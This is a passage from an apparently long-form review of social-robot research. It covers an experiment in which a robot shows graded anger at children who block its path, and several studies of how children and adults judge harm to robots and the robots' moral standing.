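A counter running from 0 to 100 controlled how angry the robot appeared. It rose by 2 for each second that someone stood in the way and fell by 0.5 for each second that nobody did. The robot showed mild anger from 65 and strong anger from 95. A child who blocked it continuously would see mild anger after about 33 seconds and strong anger after about 48. After the counter reached 100, the robot needed 70 seconds undisturbed to return to its normal manner. The researchers chose a slow decline because human anger also rises faster than it fades.

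In an online survey, 112 adults recognised all three styles as anger. In the main experiment, 23 children aged 7 to 9 each met the robot four times, once in each style and once in a normal condition where it just kept asking them to move. The same machine wore a different hat and name tag each time so that it would seem to be a different robot. Each meeting lasted six minutes, and the children did arithmetic in between. The team varied the order of the conditions from child to child.

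Because it is hard to get a child to misbehave spontaneously four times in an afternoon, the researchers used an adult assistant to prompt the behavior. He told the child that the robot was patrolling the room, stood in front of it to show what happened, and invited the child to try. He then withdrew to a corner and said the child was free to do anything. If the child was not interacting with the robot after three minutes, or again after five, he encouraged them once. The researchers counted only what the children did while he was sitting down.

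Only furious anger produced a statistically significant drop in obstruction. Children obstructed the furious robot 2.91 times on average, compared with 4.65 times for the normal one (p = .011). Quiet anger had no detectable effect (p = 1). Scolding had none either (p = .158), although the children rated the scolding robot as more intelligent than the furious one.

But furious anger did not significantly reduce the total time that children spent in the robot's way. Duration matters because a child who stands in front of a robot for five minutes counts as a single obstruction. Nishiwaki and colleagues suggest that a few children undeterred by any kind of anger may have hidden an effect on duration. Expressing anger would do little to help a working robot that met such children.

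Afterwards, 15 of the 23 children said that at least some of the robots had seemed troubled. Four said they felt sorry for the robot, while 13 said they were curious or amused. One child expressed both feelings: "I felt sorry for [the robot], but I give priority to curiosity." The children in the mall had said similar things. Nine children described the furious robot as scary, and the authors suspect that it worked because of fear, though they did not measure fear directly. Seven also called the scolding robot scary, so fear may be only part of the explanation.

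It is debatable whether any of this was abuse. An adult assistant had shown the children how to block the robot and told them they could, and two children said it did not look as if it was really patrolling. The researchers acknowledge the resemblance to Albert Bandura's Bobo doll experiments, in which children copied an adult who attacked a doll, but reply that children in the mall also learned from watching others, and that most children paid the assistant almost no attention once he had sat down. That is a reasonable defence of the experiment as a test of how one child begins to obstruct the robot. The team has not tested whether fury would work on five children egging each other on.

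Protecting a robot by frightening children is also questionable. Nishiwaki and colleagues suggest that robots show anger only to children who persistently ignore polite requests, and in schools only if parents and teachers agree. They also take seriously the view that robots should never show anger, and that adults should instead teach children not to mistreat robots, as they do with animals. Like Robovie's protests in the closet study, the anger presents the machine as having feelings, but here the aim is to change the child's behavior. Nishiwaki and colleagues ask who would be responsible if the anger frightened a child too much, and leave the question open.

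Kanda has since worked on a different approach with Chang, Rea and colleagues. In *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots* (2026), they set out to design a robot that people would obey because it seemed capable and worthy of respect, without relying on the authority of a particular person or organisation.

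## Later studies of how children judge harm to robots

In the closet study, two hidden people controlled Robovie's speech and movements, so the children were judging a robot unlike any on sale. Shen's 2015 dissertation, *Children’s Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot*, which Kahn supervised, tested whether children would show the same concern for a robot sold in shops.

### Hitting a toy robot with a book

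The robot was RoboMe, a 12-inch humanoid made by WowWee, with an iPhone for a face. It ran on its own app without a hidden operator and introduced itself as Momo. Half of the 120 children were aged 8–9 and half were 14–15. Half of all the children met the complete robot, and the others met only the phone on a stand, running the same software.

Each child spent about eight minutes with Momo. Momo told a silly joke and returned a compliment, and the version with a body also shook hands and danced. Shen made sure every child saw it fail to answer properly at least twice. Then an assistant came in to fetch a book and asked Momo "How are you?" five times without getting a proper answer, because the software mistook the question for "How old are you?" The assistant said this was frustrating, hit Momo on the head with the book and left. Momo looked dazed, then reported that it had lost some data.

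Shen used the moral-domain test, replacing New Guinea with the Comoros, and scored it in two ways. The traditional scoring accepted only the kinds of reasons that earlier researchers had counted as moral, such as Momo's welfare or fairness to it. The expanded scoring also accepted the simple statement that Momo had feelings, even programmed ones. The table gives percentages of the 30 children in each group.

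| Answer | Robot, 8–9 | Robot, 14–15 | Phone only, 8–9 | Phone only, 14–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not all right to hit Momo | 100 | 90 | 100 | 57 |
| Passed the traditional test | 77 | 30 | 47 | 13 |
| Passed the expanded test | 93 | 43 | 47 | 17 |

Shen concludes that most children thought they had a moral obligation not to harm the robot. This is true of the two age groups combined, with 68% passing the expanded test and 53% the traditional one, but most of the teenagers passed neither.

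The traditional figure is the better one to compare with the closet study, where 31% passed. Momo, a foot-high toy that misunderstood "How are you?", did better than Robovie, which two people were controlling, probably because children generally treat physical harm as more serious than unfairness or hurt feelings. In Kahn's study, 74% of children passed the test for a person put in a closet, while 90% of the children who met Momo passed the traditional test for a person hit with a book. Robovie therefore received about 42% as many full moral judgements as a person did, and Momo about 59%. The children's ages do not explain the remaining gap, because teenagers were the less sympathetic group in both studies and made up half of Shen's sample but only a third of Kahn's.

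Momo also gave the children less to repeat than Robovie had, because it reported a technical fault, not a moral complaint. Its dazed face was still a hint, but the children had to come up with the moral reasons themselves.

Having a body made a clear difference, though not mainly because a body can break. When Shen left out reasons about physical welfare, the share of children who passed for the robot stayed the same. Most of them had talked about its feelings. But the robot had also shaken hands and danced before the assistant hit it, so the children may have cared more about it for that reason.

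Shen found no sign that teenagers care less about robots because they are more used to machines. Experience with smartphones, robots or computers did not significantly affect whether a child passed the expanded test, and did not explain the age difference. The questionnaire mostly measured ownership and hours of use, which may be a poor measure of how well a child understands a robot.

### Are robots a new category of being?

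Kahn and his colleagues proposed in 2011 that children who grow up with social robots are forming a new category of being, which draws on their ideas about people, animals and objects but matches none of them. The children who would not call Robovie living or non-living fit this proposal. Shen tested it further by asking each child about a person, a pet and a phone that could only call and text. These are the percentages among children who met the robot.

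| Judgement | Age | Momo | Person | Pet | Basic phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting it is morally wrong (expanded test) | 8–9 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 3 |
| | 14–15 | 43 | 97 | 100 | 0 |
| Not all right to own and sell it | 8–9 | 7 | 100 | 3 | 0 |
| | 14–15 | 0 | 100 | 7 | 0 |
| Not all right to experiment on it | 8–9 | 55 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| | 14–15 | 3 | 100 | 67 | 0 |

Shen also asked whether each of them had a *right* not to be owned or experimented on, which made five measures. The younger children's answers about Momo differed significantly from their answers about a pet on only one measure, and the teenagers' answers about Momo differed from those about the phone only on hitting. Shen considers Momo's profile largely unique, but a simpler reading is that the younger children may have thought of Momo as something like a pet, and the teenagers may have thought of it as something like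 a phone that some of them felt people shouldn't hit.

Group percentages are also weak evidence of how an individual child categorizes robots. If 43% of teenagers think it is morally wrong to hit a robot, some teenagers may class the robot with animals and the rest with objects, with no one placing it in between.

The children's reasons support the proposal better. Some said that Momo's feelings were programmed but still mattered. One 14-year-old argued that if "this code is making them feel sad, then they are still sad". Of the children who passed the expanded test for the robot, 10 of the 28 younger ones and 7 of the 13 teenagers gave this kind of reason. No child gave one for the person, the pet or the basic phone. This looks like a way of thinking that children reserve for machines with a personality. A cartoon character would have been a stricter comparison, though, because a child might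 also say that somebody made up the character's feelings and still object to hurting it.

Among the children who met the robot, 70% of the younger ones said it was not all right to hit the basic phone, but only one of them passed the moral test for it. Researchers who ask only whether hitting is all right will therefore also count objections made for the owner's sake.

### Stories about a boy, a robot and a toy bear

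In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2025) told participants illustrated stories, with no robot present. In the stories, a boy called Matt pushed Drew onto the ground or called him a mean name. Drew was a boy, a robot or a toy bear, and the stories were otherwise the same.

In the first experiment, 116 children aged 4 to 13 each heard about one version of Drew. They said whether he was hurt and, if so, whether it was a teeny bit, a little bit or a lot, on a scale from 0 to 3. They also answered similar questions about his mind, based on a distinction that the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner made in 2007 between the mental capacities of *agency* and *experience*. Agency covers planning, remembering, communicating and self-control, while experience covers states such as fear, anger, hunger and happiness. In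 the 2007 study, adults tended to blame things they thought had agency and to protect things they thought had experience. On that pattern, people who think a robot can plan but cannot feel would hold it morally accountable but grant it little moral standing.

For the second experiment, the researchers gave the same stories to 156 American adults online. The table shows the average ratings.

| Rating (0–3) | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
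|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, children | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Harm, adults | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Agency, children | 2.26 | 2.19 | 0.90 |
| Agency, adults | 2.49 | 1.79 | 0.35 |
| Experience, children | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Experience, adults | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

Adults thought the robot could plan and remember fairly well (agency) but could feel almost nothing (experience), and they rated it no more harmed than the bear. Their ratings of harm correlated with their ratings of experience but not significantly with those of agency. The children gave the robot about as much agency as the boy and a good deal of experience. They wanted similar punishment for attacking the boy (2.58) and the robot (2.43), and less for attacking the bear (1.56).

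The children's answers are harder to interpret because the bear scored 2.04 for harm, not far below the robot. When the researchers counted only yes-or-no answers, the three victims did not differ. The gap between the boy and the robot narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06), but with about 39 children per victim, this result is weak evidence that children consider the two equally harmed.

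The adults' answers help show whether concern for robots recovers after adolescence, which the closet study left open. Severson had already given the full moral test to both adults and children after showing them Pleo, the robot dinosaur. Shen reports that 42% of the 7-year-olds and 52% of the 10-year-olds judged it morally wrong to hit Pleo, but only 12% of the adults did. So far nothing suggests a recovery. However, Severson points out that children who grow up with robots may keep their views as adults, and comparing today's children with today's adults cannot rule that out.

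### Permission to harm and willingness to share

A child can think that Drew was hurt without thinking that Matt did anything wrong, so in their third experiment Reinecke and colleagues asked whether it was okay for Matt to act as he did. This time 148 children aged 5 to 10 each judged his treatment of all three victims. They thought it more acceptable to mistreat the robot than the boy, but the difference between the bear and the boy was nearly four times as large.

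Older children were more permissive towards Matt when his victim was the robot or the bear, and wanted less punishment for him. They also attributed less of a mind to the robot, and the decline was steeper for experience than for agency. Ascribing experience to a victim predicted children's moral judgements better than ascribing agency did. The researchers suggest that children come to care less about robots as they learn to deny that robots have feelings. This is plausible, but the experiment compared different children at each age and did not follow the same children over time.

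Reinecke and colleagues also did not ask the children for their reasons. They acknowledge that a child who said "not okay" may have been thinking of the robot's value to someone else. This is a real problem, because some children in Shen's study objected to hitting a basic phone.

In the fourth experiment, 151 children, again aged 5 to 10, received four tokens at a time and could share them with a boy, a robot, a toy bear or a rock. They could exchange the tokens they kept for a prize. The boy and the robot each received significantly more than the rock, but no other difference between recipients was significant. Older children gave less to the robot, the bear and the rock relative to the boy.

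Children gave more tokens to recipients they thought had more of a mind, and in these decisions agency mattered about as much as experience. Sharing may therefore measure something other than concern about harm. For example, a child might give tokens to a robot because the robot could use them.

Some children also gave tokens to the rock. The researchers had hoped that having to give up tokens would show whether children were only pretending to care, but admit that it did not settle the question. They also suspect that the children gave more because an experimenter was watching.

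The radio report contrasted Pleo with a stuffed dog, but according to Shen, Severson's dissertation found no significant difference in pretence between Pleo and the things she compared it with, including a stuffed animal. Severson concluded that her question had probably failed to draw out children's tendency to pretend. If so, their denials about Pleo are weaker evidence of sincere belief than the radio report suggested.

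### Robovie, NAO and household machines

Robovie looks fairly mechanical, so the teenagers in the closet study might have had more sympathy for a different robot. Kanda and Ishiguro helped test part of this idea in Italy. In *A Robot Is Not Worth Another* (2020), Manzi, Peretti and colleagues analysed the answers of 144 children aged 5, 7 and 9, who saw a picture of a person and one of either Robovie or NAO. NAO is a smaller humanoid with legs, three-fingered hands and a more human-looking face. The children did not meet either robot, and the 25 questions were about mental states, not harm.

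Children answered five questions in each of five categories, and said yes to an average of 4.6 per category for the person and 2.7 for the robots. The 5-year-olds attributed more to the robots than older children did, and ranked NAO above Robovie only on perception and knowledge. The 7- and 9-year-olds ranked NAO higher in every category except imagination. Appearance therefore seems to matter more as children get older, and the teenagers might have felt more sympathy for a robot with a more human face. But appearance probably does not explain the whole age difference, because other researchers have found a similar decline with other machines.

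In *The minds of machines*, Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023) showed 127 American children aged 4 to 11 short videos of the robot NAO, a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. Most children already knew Alexa and the Roomba, but few knew NAO. The researchers asked them what each machine could feel and think, and whether it was okay to hit it or yell at it.

On a scale from 0 (okay) to 3 (very much not okay), the children's average objection to hitting or yelling was 1.95 for Alexa, 1.92 for NAO and 1.84 for the Roomba, with no significant difference between them. Objections fell by 0.14 points with each year of age, or about one point between the ages of 4 and 11. As in Shen's study, previous exposure to such technology had no significant effect.

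The children protected the Roomba almost as much as NAO, even though they credited it with less than half as much experience (0.35 against 0.83, also out of 3). Beliefs about feelings are therefore unlikely to be the only reason they objected. One 10-year-old said that yelling might break the microphone, while another said that the robot would feel sad. Flanagan and colleagues think that children were concerned about both property and feelings, and their scale could not separate the two.

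Reinecke and colleagues cite earlier studies that found a similar age difference. In *Children's perceptions of the moral worth of live agents, robots, and inanimate objects*, Sommer, Nielsen and colleagues (2019) found that children considered it wrong to harm a robot but worse to harm a living being, and that younger children credited robots with more moral worth. A 2021 study by Girouard-Hallam and others found that younger children were also readier to grant moral standing to voice assistants. Reinecke and colleagues caution that their own results, from a humanoid robot, may not apply to chatbots.

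### Blaming a robot

Flanagan's team also asked about harm that the machines did to people. In one story, NAO or the Roomba hurt someone's toe while doing its normal job. Few children said the machine had done it on purpose (7% for NAO and 3% for the Roomba), but most thought it could have chosen not to (82% for NAO and 74% for the Roomba). Children answered similarly when NAO or Alexa said something that made a person cry. Older children were less likely to think the machines had a choice.

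Many of these children thought the machine could act otherwise, which is one condition for holding it morally accountable. The researchers did not ask whether it deserved blame, so it is unclear whether the children also held it accountable.

In a 2012 experiment by Kahn's group, 40 undergraduates each played a game with Robovie, which misjudged their performance and so denied them a $20 prize. Robovie claimed responsibility for the decision and asserted its authority. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2013) describe in *Coding Manual for the Study* how they recorded the students' responses, separating objections that accused the robot from those that did not. In an interview after the game, they asked the students the same questions about Robovie, a person and a vending machine.

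Sixty-five percent of the students held Robovie accountable to some degree. They blamed it less than they would have blamed a person, but more than they would have blamed a vending machine. As with the protests in the closet study, the script may have encouraged this answer, because in it the robot claims responsibility. Still, the result fits Reinecke's study, in which adults thought a robot could plan and remember but could hardly be hurt. An adult with that view can be angry with Robovie over the $20 and also see nothing wrong with shutting it in a closet.
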